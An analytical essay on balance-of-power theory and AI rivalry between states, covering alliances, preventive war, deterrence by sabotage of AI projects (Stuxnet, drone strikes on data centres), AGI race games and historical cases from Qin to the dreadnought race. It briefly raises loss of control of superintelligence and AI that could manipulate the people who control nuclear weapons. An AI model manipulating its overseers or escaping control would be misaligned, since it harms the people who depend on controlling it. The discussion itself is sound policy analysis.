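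Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains one reason why states may do too little to stop a common enemy. Protection from that enemy benefits every ally, whoever pays for it. Suppose four states fear the same neighbour, and a warship costs its buyer 1 unit and reduces each state's expected losses by 0.4. The ship is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to its buyer, so nobody buys it. In the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany.

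Governments also misjudge who threatens them. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against whoever looks most dangerous, judging by distance and apparent intentions as well as strength. AI makes that judgement harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach very different views of who is ahead.

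Other states join the stronger side because they expect to share its gains. Italy, for instance, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost won. A leader in AI can reward its followers with chips and access to models. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is the site of Stargate, a $30 billion American-backed data centre.

Alliances now mostly reinforce the American lead. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of chip-making machines to China, which fits Walt's theory if they fear China more than the United States. Even if every other country joined China, the coalition would have only 28 percent of the world's compute, compared with 72 percent for the United States. It could do more to limit American growth in compute by withholding supplies, since the United States cannot add much without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But Taiwan and South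 Korea rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to try.

Lars-Erik Cederman, a political scientist, used computer simulations to study how balances of power form and collapse. In *Emergent Polarity* (1994) and *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), he placed many small states on a grid. Some attacked neighbours they expected to beat, while others fought only in self-defence. A winner absorbed the loser's territory and used its resources in later wars. Most earlier theories had taken the great powers as given, but in Cederman's model the simulation determined how many there were.

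He found that fierce competition could end with one dominant state instead of a balance, and that defensive alliances did not reliably prevent this. For example, suppose an aggressive state has 35 percent of the world's power, two allies have 40 percent between them, and two outsiders have 15 and 10 percent. If the allies defend only each other, the aggressor can conquer both outsiders and then face the alliance with 60 percent against 40. If all four had combined at the start, they would have had 65 percent against 35.

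In Cederman's model, states grow only by conquest. The United States built its lead in compute by buying chips, which takes no territory and is less likely than conquest to alarm other countries into forming a coalition.

### Why a declining state might attack first

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

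Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 according to their strength, 70 to 30. Either can start a war, which the stronger side has a 70 percent chance of winning. The winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Both expect the weaker state to grow until the odds reverse.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful division today | 70 | 30 |
| War today | 60 | 20 |
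| Permanent division of 65 to 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Peaceful division after the shift | 30 | 70 |

Both states would do better with a permanent 65-35 split in the declining state's favor than with a war today. But once the rising state is stronger, it can expect 60 from a war, so it has no reason to settle for 35. The declining state foresees this and attacks now.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced this kind of breakdown to large and rapid shifts in power. After the shift in the example, even a moderate rival would insist on the 60 it could expect from fighting, leaving the declining state at most 40. The declining state still does better by attacking such a rival if the shift reduces its expected winnings by more than the combined cost of a war. Here they fall by 40 and a war costs 20. If the shift came in many small steps, the two sides could adjust the division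 each time, and no single step would be worth a war.

Governments also have to guess whether the shift will happen. If the declining state would lose 10 from a war today and 40 from the shift, it should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 25 percent likely.

AI could transform the strategic situation too quickly for states to adjust gradually. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that this could happen within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers took many years to learn how to manage nuclear rivalry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

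Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. In the example, those policymakers would put the probability of the shift well below 25 percent. Their complacency may prevent a war, but it could also lead governments to ignore the danger of losing control of their own AI.

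The harm from war matters even more. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. If the declining state would lose 500 in a war instead of 10, even preventing a certain loss of 40 would not justify fighting. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

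### Deterrence by sabotage

A threatened state might prefer sabotage to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the methods they expect, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

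Sabotage makes sense only if it is unlikely to start a larger war. Suppose an operation would bring the weaker state a net benefit of 30 units but might lead to a nuclear war that would do it 500 units of harm. The state gains on average only if the risk of nuclear war is below 6 percent.

The threat can keep a balance only if the weaker state notices a bid for dominance in time. Brundage points out that governments can already estimate roughly how much compute others have, because large data centres and the supply of advanced chips are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, who really controls them, or how efficiently their owners train models. A foreign government that relied on public information would also miss unreleased models.

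A gradual bid for dominance also gives a much less clear warning than a missile launch, with no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems largely take over the work of improving AI, but at Anthropic that change has so far been gradual.

The leader must also know who attacked it and why. Training runs can fail because of faulty chips or programming errors, and an attack mistaken for one of these faults delays the project without warning the leader to stop. But if the attacker claims responsibility, the leader can look for the weakness that the attacker exploited and repair it. The leader might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

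The project must also remain vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly so that each could still retaliate. An AI leader has stronger reasons to protect its data centres, because many of the measures that keep out saboteurs also keep out thieves. To prevent a model from existing, an attack has to come before training ends, because the owner can copy the finished model's files to many places.

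Finally, after an attack, the leader must stop the dangerous project without starting a war, and the attackers must leave the leader's other AI work alone. If the leader expects rivals to sabotage everything it does, it gains nothing by stopping.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

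Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and use inspections to reduce uncertainty. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact red line. Nuclear deterrence can too, but a vague line may lead a nervous government to attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. Inspections would help more than the threat of sabotage, though states that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need for sabotage.

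### Games in which both sides lose

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival regardless of what the rival does, so both choose sabotage. RAND published the paper, and had also released a prisoner's dilemma model of the AGI race in 2025.

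Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the same structure with the decision to race for AGI. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and end up with less than if neither had.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and sudden breakthroughs that produce decisive weapons. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation because players can punish a cheat later. The threat of later punishment is much weaker if a breakthrough could end the game.

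Root's last extension adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose each country expects to lose 2 from these dangers if one country races and 3 if both do. A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if its rival is racing, a country gets −1 by racing too and −2 by holding back. Each country should therefore hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and race if it expects the other to race. Cooperation depends on trust, or on a way to check what the other side is doing.

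Root's models cannot show which game the two governments are playing, because the results depend on the payoffs he chose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have begun a race to superintelligence. They see little public evidence that China is trying to build it first, but warn that China may feel compelled to try if Washington acts as though it already is. They identify three dangers in such a race: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of its superintelligence.

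A state can also limit the harm its rivals could do to it without attacking them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. Such measures weaken the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, if resilience cut the loss from a shift in power from 40 to 15, a government would attack only if it thought the shift had at least a 67 percent chance.

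### What sabotage and air strikes achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of successful sabotage by software. It infected the machines controlling centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Those machines had no direct internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a portable drive. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

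Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. A delay of a few months did little to stop a decades-old programme, but in AI it could erase most of a leader's four-month lead. An attack that secretly corrupted a training run might cause such a delay, although the leader could restart from an earlier saved version.

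Bombing damaged Iran's nuclear sites but also made the programme harder to observe. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked the sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. President Trump said the American strikes had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with United Nations inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

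Iran at first responded to the American strikes only with a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and it gave warning beforehand. But according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at several Gulf states. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how China or the United States would respond to an attack on its data centres.

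Iran's retaliation included the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Fortune (2026), a drone that landed nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, though Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) attributes that damage to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the attack knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

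The attack shows that cheap weapons can disable expensive computing infrastructure. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran later named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies as targets and threatened to destroy the Stargate site, but did not carry out the threat. Stargate's cost would cover more than 850,000 Shahed-type drones at $35,000 each. But Iran was retaliating for a war, not trying to stop an AI project, so the attack is weak evidence about whether states would risk a war to stop such a project.

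Removing a whole country's lead would also be far harder than damaging a few buildings. An attacker would have to destroy about 86 percent of American compute to bring it down to China's level. If American compute kept growing at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, the country could recover from losing half of it in about seven months. Attacking the Taiwanese chip factories would make that recovery much slower, but it would also cut off chip supplies to most of the attacker's potential allies.

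Most American data centres are far beyond the range of a Shahed. An enemy could smuggle drones closer, as Ukraine did in its 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, but sustained attacks on American territory would risk nuclear war. Data centres in smaller countries are easier targets. After the March attack, Amazon urged customers to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. If companies avoid building in exposed countries, physical attacks will concentrate compute in the states best able to protect it.

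### Nuclear weapons against an AI leader

Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that even if rivals fail to slow the leader, it might be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do what it liked to the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while its army is losing. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

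Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher even if it is much weaker. An AI leader might therefore force a nuclear-armed rival to give way in a minor border dispute, but not when the rival's survival is at stake.

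To escape this restraint, the leader would need to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept nearly all of those launched. Suppose the opponent has 200 weapons and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 13 percent, and on average two survive. At 99.9 percent, the leader would still have an 18 percent chance of missing at least one. Fearon adds that the leader could never test such an operation realistically, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds.

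The calculation is too favourable to the defender if one fault can disable many weapons at once, as a cyberattack on the communications that carry launch orders might. Fearon suggests isolating nuclear systems more strictly and using printed codes, and he expects any such disruption to be temporary. But Stuxnet reached isolated machines at Natanz, so isolation is not a complete defence.

Missile defence has different weaknesses. An opponent could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. The leader would also have to build and deploy its new sensors and interceptors, which would give the opponent time to respond.

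*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposing view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's reluctance to plan for abilities that nobody can yet describe, arguing that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine.

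Fearon has the better case when the leader must turn its lead into factories and weapons, because its opponents can respond while it builds. His case is weaker against AI that could manipulate the people who control the weapons, and he accepts he has no answer to that. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might use them first in a crisis. It might also spread them more widely or let computers launch them, which would make an accident more likely.

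Nuclear weapons can preserve a balance of power only among the nine states that have them. An AI leader could still threaten or outgrow states without them, unless a nuclear ally protected those states. Some of them might build nuclear weapons of their own. More countries could then resist conquest, but each new programme would give neighbouring states a reason to attack before it was finished.

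## Rival states before industry

Wars fought before 1945 are better evidence than later ones of how far a leading state could go by conquest, because no state had nuclear weapons to protect it. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. In Europe, several rulers tried to dominate the continent between 1495 and 1815, but none succeeded for more than a few years. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compared these two periods in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) and argued that neither outcome was inevitable.

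### How Qin conquered China

China's rival states looked balanced for a long time. Hui dates the system from 656 BC, when an alliance led by Qi stopped Chu, a large southern state, from expanding northwards. Over the next three centuries Jin, Wu and Wei also rose and lost their lead. By 300 BC, bids for domination had been failing for more than 350 years, longer than the whole European period in Hui's comparison.

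Qin was one of the weaker great powers until it began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It copied most of them from its rivals, especially Wei, but applied them more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, whose authority reached down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 after them.

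Qin lay in the far west, so distance should have weakened its armies as they marched east. It dealt with this by seizing nearby land first and using each gain as a base for the next campaign.

The other six states had good reason to unite against Qin, but they fought 27 of those 95 wars among themselves, and Qin often invaded while they were fighting each other. The main threat was also hard to identify, because Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin until an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. By then, most of the others had lost too much to resist Qin alone. Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did not cripple it.

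Qin also won by deceit. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. After he did so, Qin gave him only 6 li. By 257 BC Qin held about half of the states' combined territory, but an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated it in 247 BC. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again.

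Qin grew stronger through conquest because it could govern the territory it took. Its rivals had built orderly administrations, which Qin turned into prefectures and counties. Qin also killed captured soldiers in large numbers so that defeated states could not recover. In terms of the contest models, Qin reinvested its winnings, and its rivals had no protected income to help them catch up.

### Why nobody conquered Europe

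The kings of France and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, were the first to try to dominate early modern Europe. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left less money for later ones, since lenders often took over the right to collect future taxes. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied. Victors could seldom tax or even hold what they had conquered, and as a result many wars left borders little changed. Hui describes this as a balance of the states' weaknesses more than of their strengths.

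Prussia and Russia later built stronger administrations. They and Austria then divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, so the balance among the great powers did not protect weaker states such as Poland.

The French Revolution gave France methods close to Qin's, including universal conscription, uniform taxes and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon controlled most of the continent west of Russia. But he depended on other rulers, as Qin had not. Allies supplied about half of the 600,000 men he assembled against Russia in 1812, and two of them, Prussia and Austria, changed sides the following year. Napoleon could hardly have destroyed their armies beforehand, as Qin would have, because he needed them. Britain was also rich enough to pay his enemies and tempt his allies to join them.

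Hui contrasts this with the 600,000 of its own subjects that Qin sent to fight Chu, although France alone may have had more people than all the warring Chinese states combined. Ancient chroniclers often exaggerated the size of armies, so the Chinese figure is less reliable than the French one.

A weakness in Hui's argument is how she classifies reforms. She calls borrowing by France and Spain a "self-weakening expedient" but counts Britain's national debt as a strength, because Britain drew money directly from its population through a reliable public system instead of signing away its taxes. Still, it is easier to judge whether a war loan was good or bad after the war. Other scholars think that Napoleon lost because he overreached in Russia and that alliances mattered little. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack bystanders, so the important choice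 is when and how to do it.

### How often one power dominated

Two cases cannot show which outcome is more common. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of state systems that most international relations theorists had ignored. They include the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

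The editors counted a state as a hegemon over another if it effectively controlled the other's foreign policy. They counted a whole system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, even if some neighbours stayed independent. By this standard, their case studies repeatedly ended in hegemony. When they counted decades across a larger set of systems, balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were about equally common. Counting decades gives heavy weight to long-lived empires. China's Han dynasty, for example, adds some forty decades of domination but resulted from only one contest.

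The case studies also help explain why resistance failed. States that feared a nearby enemy often called in a stronger state from farther away. In about 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and within sixty years it controlled Greece. In Mexico, the city of Tlaxcala joined the Spanish against the Aztecs in 1519. The alliance defeated the Aztecs, and Spain then took control of the region.

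The difficulty of governing conquered land and the arrival of new powers from outside did more than alliances to stop expansion. Large empires were fragile until rulers found better methods of administration. The Medes, from the mountains of Iran, joined Babylon in destroying Assyria at the end of the seventh century BC, and Russia entered European politics from the edge of the continent. But newcomers do not always restore a balance. Qin and Rome each began on the edge of an older group of states and came to rule it.

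Daniel Nexon drew a similar lesson in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), where he reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they undermine the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies the successors of Alexander the Great and two periods of division in China, and argues that systems with three great powers have a particular weakness. When one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize its territory, because each fears what the other would gain by getting there first.

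### Fewer states, but no empire

Europe stayed divided, but among far fewer states. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He thought war was the main reason. Rulers needed soldiers to survive, and they built tax offices, courts and bureaucracies to pay for them. Rulers who could not raise enough money lost their independence to better-funded rivals.

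In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly argued that rulers got the means to wage war in different ways. Russia had few rich towns to tax and relied on force, while the Dutch and the Venetians could borrow from their own merchants. Large states with both a big rural population and a commercial economy, such as France and Britain, eventually had the advantage because they could keep large standing armies.

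About 95 percent of Europe's political units had thus disappeared by 1900, but power was still far from concentrated in one state. On rough population figures, Russia was the largest, with a little over a quarter of Europe's people, and the effective number of states was about seven. The great powers still kept one another in check, though this may have mattered little to the people of an absorbed principality.

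War explains the timing of the fall in the number of European states less well than it explains the overall fall. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), Scott Abramson collected data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones continued to thrive well into the period when cannon and standing armies should have eliminated them. He attributes this mainly to trade and towns, which gave small states enough wealth to survive. Much of the decline came later. Napoleon's failed attempt to dominate Europe did much to reduce Germany from roughly 300 territories to 39 states by 1815, and the unification of Italy and Germany removed most of the rest by 1871.

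Tilly's argument is also vulnerable to survivorship bias. Historians know the states that survived to 1900 well and can easily find the wars and taxes that made them strong, but many of the states that vanished had also fought hard and taxed heavily. A fair test would have to follow all 500 states from the start, which is why Abramson's data is valuable.

### The gunpowder tournament

Constant rivalry also changed Europe's position in the world. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman modelled European war as a repeated tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize such as territory or glory. Each first decides whether to pay a fixed cost, for instance to set up a navy and a tax system. Those who enter then choose how large a force to raise. Ruler 1 pays c₁ for each unit of force and ruler 2 pays c₂, and these costs include the political trouble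 of raising taxes. Hoffman uses the ratio form of the contest formula with a decisiveness of 1, and ruler 1's chance of winning comes out as

p₁ = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

A ruler's expected gain is the prize times the square of the ruler's chance of winning, minus the fixed cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10, and ruler 1 pays 1 per unit of force.

| Ruler 2's cost per unit | Ruler 2's chance if it fights | Ruler 2's expected gain | Total force raised |
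|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 33 |
| 3 | 25% | −4 | 0, because ruler 2 stays out |

In the last row, ruler 1 takes the prize without a fight. War is therefore frequent only if the prize is large compared with the fixed cost and the rulers can raise forces at similar cost.

Hoffman then assumes that armies learn by fighting. Each unit of force gives its ruler another chance to find a better weapon or tactic, and after the war both rulers adopt the best improvement either has found. The next war starts from that higher level. Both rulers move further ahead of anyone outside the tournament, though neither gains a lasting lead over the other.

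Western Europe met these conditions. Its main powers spent more than half of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries at war, they could tax heavily, and they copied one another by hiring foreign gunsmiths and officers. Hoffman estimates that the rate of successful fire per French infantryman rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750. China was usually a single empire with no neighbour of similar size, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use. Japan's civil wars brought rapid progress with guns in the late sixteenth century, but the progress stopped after the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals and unified the country.

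According to Hoffman, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. They therefore gained more than half of that territory after industrialisation had begun, when railways, steamships and factories also helped. J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), doubts that Europeans had much military advantage even before industrialisation. In Asia and Africa they often traded by permission of stronger local rulers, and in the Americas they relied on disease and on allies like Tlaxcala. Hoffman's mechanism is more convincing for ships, forts and artillery, where Europeans did have an advantage, than for land armies in general.

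The model explains the effects of a balance better than its causes, because it assumes that Europe's rulers faced similar costs. It also assumes, as Papazyan's does, that winners cannot use their prize in the next war. That assumption fits kings who fought for glory and rarely lost their thrones, but not the last century of China's Warring States period.

### Two simulations

Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets tried to reproduce the whole pattern on a computer in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square with farming began as an independent community in 1500 BC. The model's inputs were the location of farmland, elevation, and the spread of military technology from the Eurasian steppe, where people first fought on horseback.

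Communities attacked their neighbours, and larger ones were more likely to win. Winners could impose their institutions on the losers, and could do so more easily if they had better military technology. Some of these institutions helped hold a large state together but were hard to maintain, so communities tended to lose them where war was mild. Large states could break up again.

The model produced a map of where large states should have appeared up to AD 1500. The map accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the historical record, but only 16 percent when the researchers left out the spread of military technology from the steppe. This supports the idea that intense war produces large states. It is weaker evidence about the balance of power between states, because a region can look equally full of large states on such a map whether it had one large empire or three.

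*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) asks why China tended to unite and Europe did not, and tests Jared Diamond's claim that mountains and jagged coasts kept Europe divided. Hoffman had objected that more than a third of China is mountainous, compared with about a tenth of Europe. But the location of the mountains may be what matters. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate rich farming regions, while northern China has a large fertile plain with no such barrier across it.

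Their simulation begins in 1000 BC with many small cells, each its own state, and runs to AD 1500. The inputs are terrain and the productivity of farmland. Richer land supports stronger states and attracts more wars, rough terrain makes conquest harder, and large states sometimes lose territory to rebellion. The researchers measure concentration in each region with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The model reproduces China's unification and Europe's lasting division.

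Terrain alone was enough to produce this contrast, but it was not necessary, because the fertile core of northern China could also produce it. A 2020 draft, *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation*, had called terrain and farmland together necessary and sufficient within the model. The statements are compatible if the contrast disappears only when both are absent, but they do not establish which factor mattered in the real China.

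Both teams already knew the historical map they were trying to reproduce. A simulation has many adjustable settings, such as how often states fight or how easily they break up, and researchers can choose values that produce a familiar map. Removing one ingredient shows whether the simulated result depends on it, but the real map may have had different causes. If some other cause of large states also weakened with distance from the steppe, researchers using Turchin's model could mistake its effect for that of horsemen. A better test would keep the settings fixed and predict the map of a region that researchers hadn't used to choose them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues apply their model to Africa and the Americas, but in modified versions.

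Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had no consistent effect in their cases. The Aegean hindered the Persians when they invaded Greece, whereas the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Independent cities flourished on the plains of Sumer as well as in the mountains of Greece. Terrain probably affects how hard conquest is, but states with better ships, roads or officials can overcome that difficulty more easily.

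### What separated balance from conquest

There are too few cases to settle the question by counting. Hui alone gives half a dozen reasons why Napoleon failed, and we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed. Europe's wars were also not independent, since the same states fought most of them and learned from the same battles. Comparing a single region before and after a change is more informative, because its terrain stayed the same.

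| Period | Could winners use what they conquered? | Could rivals recover and copy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 656 to 356 BC | Partly | Yes, reforms spread between states | Leaders rose and fell |
| China, 356 to 221 BC | Yes, as new prefectures | Less and less | One empire |
| Europe, 1495 to 1789 | Rarely | Yes | Fewer states, but a balance |
| Europe, 1789 to 1815 | Yes, for some years | Yes, Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies | Near-domination, then a balance |

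Most states in the first row already knew how to conscript and tax, yet they still checked one another. Strong administration therefore favoured conquest only when one state went further than the rest and beat them faster than they could rebuild. France after 1789 had a comparable lead in mobilising its people, but its rivals had time to learn from their defeats. Prussia reformed its army after losing to Napoleon in 1806 and was fighting him again within seven years.

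The speed of copying therefore mattered only relative to the speed of conquest. Hoffman's rulers could always copy because they lost little when they were defeated, while Qin's rivals lost the land, taxpayers and soldiers they would have needed to copy it. Terrain and distance helped the losers by slowing the winner. Powers the winner had not yet reached also helped them, as Britain and Russia did in Napoleon's case. By 257 BC, Qin's rivals had no comparable outside power left to call on.

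## Naval and nuclear arms races

By 1900, a state needed steelworks, engine makers and a great deal of money, as well as taxpayers and soldiers, to copy a rival's best weapons. The dreadnought battleship, the aircraft carrier and the nuclear bomb each began in one country, and a rival had each of them within about four years. But most states have never had any of the three.

### A new battleship and the old fleets

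A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns, assorted smaller guns, and piston engines that could drive it at 15 to 18 knots but often broke down at full speed. HMS Dreadnought, which the British navy commissioned in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side. Its turbine engines could sustain almost 21 knots. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, the builders had started work only 14 months before the ship was commissioned.

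Older battleships could neither outshoot HMS Dreadnought nor escape from it. This was a problem for Britain, which owned more of the older ships than any other country. *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, reports that critics blamed Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, for throwing away Britain's lead. But other countries were about to build such ships anyway. An Italian engineer had published the idea in 1903, Japan had started a similar ship five months before Britain did, and the United States was planning two, though it didn't finish them until 1910.

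Suppose a leading naval power has 40 old battleships, its rival has 20, and a new design makes all 60 worthless. If the leader then builds four new ships a year and the rival builds three, the leader's advantage falls from 2:1 to 4:3. After such a change, a state's position depends on how fast it can build, and Britain still had its shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue.

Germany commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909, less than three years after Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. He expected Britain to make concessions rather than risk war with Germany. Germany planned three large ships a year from 1906 and four from 1908. In 1909 Britain suspected Germany of secretly building even faster, and ordered eight in one year.

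When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour), and Germany had 17. Counting ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Germany was therefore only four ships short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required, but reaching that number would not have won a battle. Under Lanchester's square law, if 45 ships fought 30 equally good ones to the end, 33 of the 45 would survive. Losing 12 ships might have frightened Britain if France or Russia had been waiting to attack the rest. But Britain settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, so this danger had largely gone before the race became serious.

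Germany lacked the revenue to build much faster. Britain's "People's Budget" of 1909 raised taxes on high incomes and land, and the government pushed it through despite a constitutional crisis. The German central government depended mostly on borrowing, customs duties and taxes on goods, because the German states guarded their right to tax incomes. When the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed a wider inheritance tax in 1909, parliament rejected it and he resigned. Germany also needed a large army against France and Russia, while Britain, as an island, could manage with a small one.

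1914-1918-online adds that many historians of the British navy now think the German challenge mattered less to British policy than people once believed. Britain planned mainly against France and Russia until after 1906. If so, part of the British lead was a by-product of defending an empire.

A country that could not build a dreadnought could buy one, but it needed the seller's goodwill until the ship was delivered. Brazil ordered its first two from British shipyards and received one in January 1910, the same month the US Navy commissioned its first. That November the crews mutinied against the government over flogging and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's purchase had already led Argentina to order two from American yards, and Chile later ordered its own from Britain. Brazil sold a third ship, still unfinished, to the Ottoman Empire in December 1913, and Britain seized it in August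 1914 before the Ottoman crew could sail it home.

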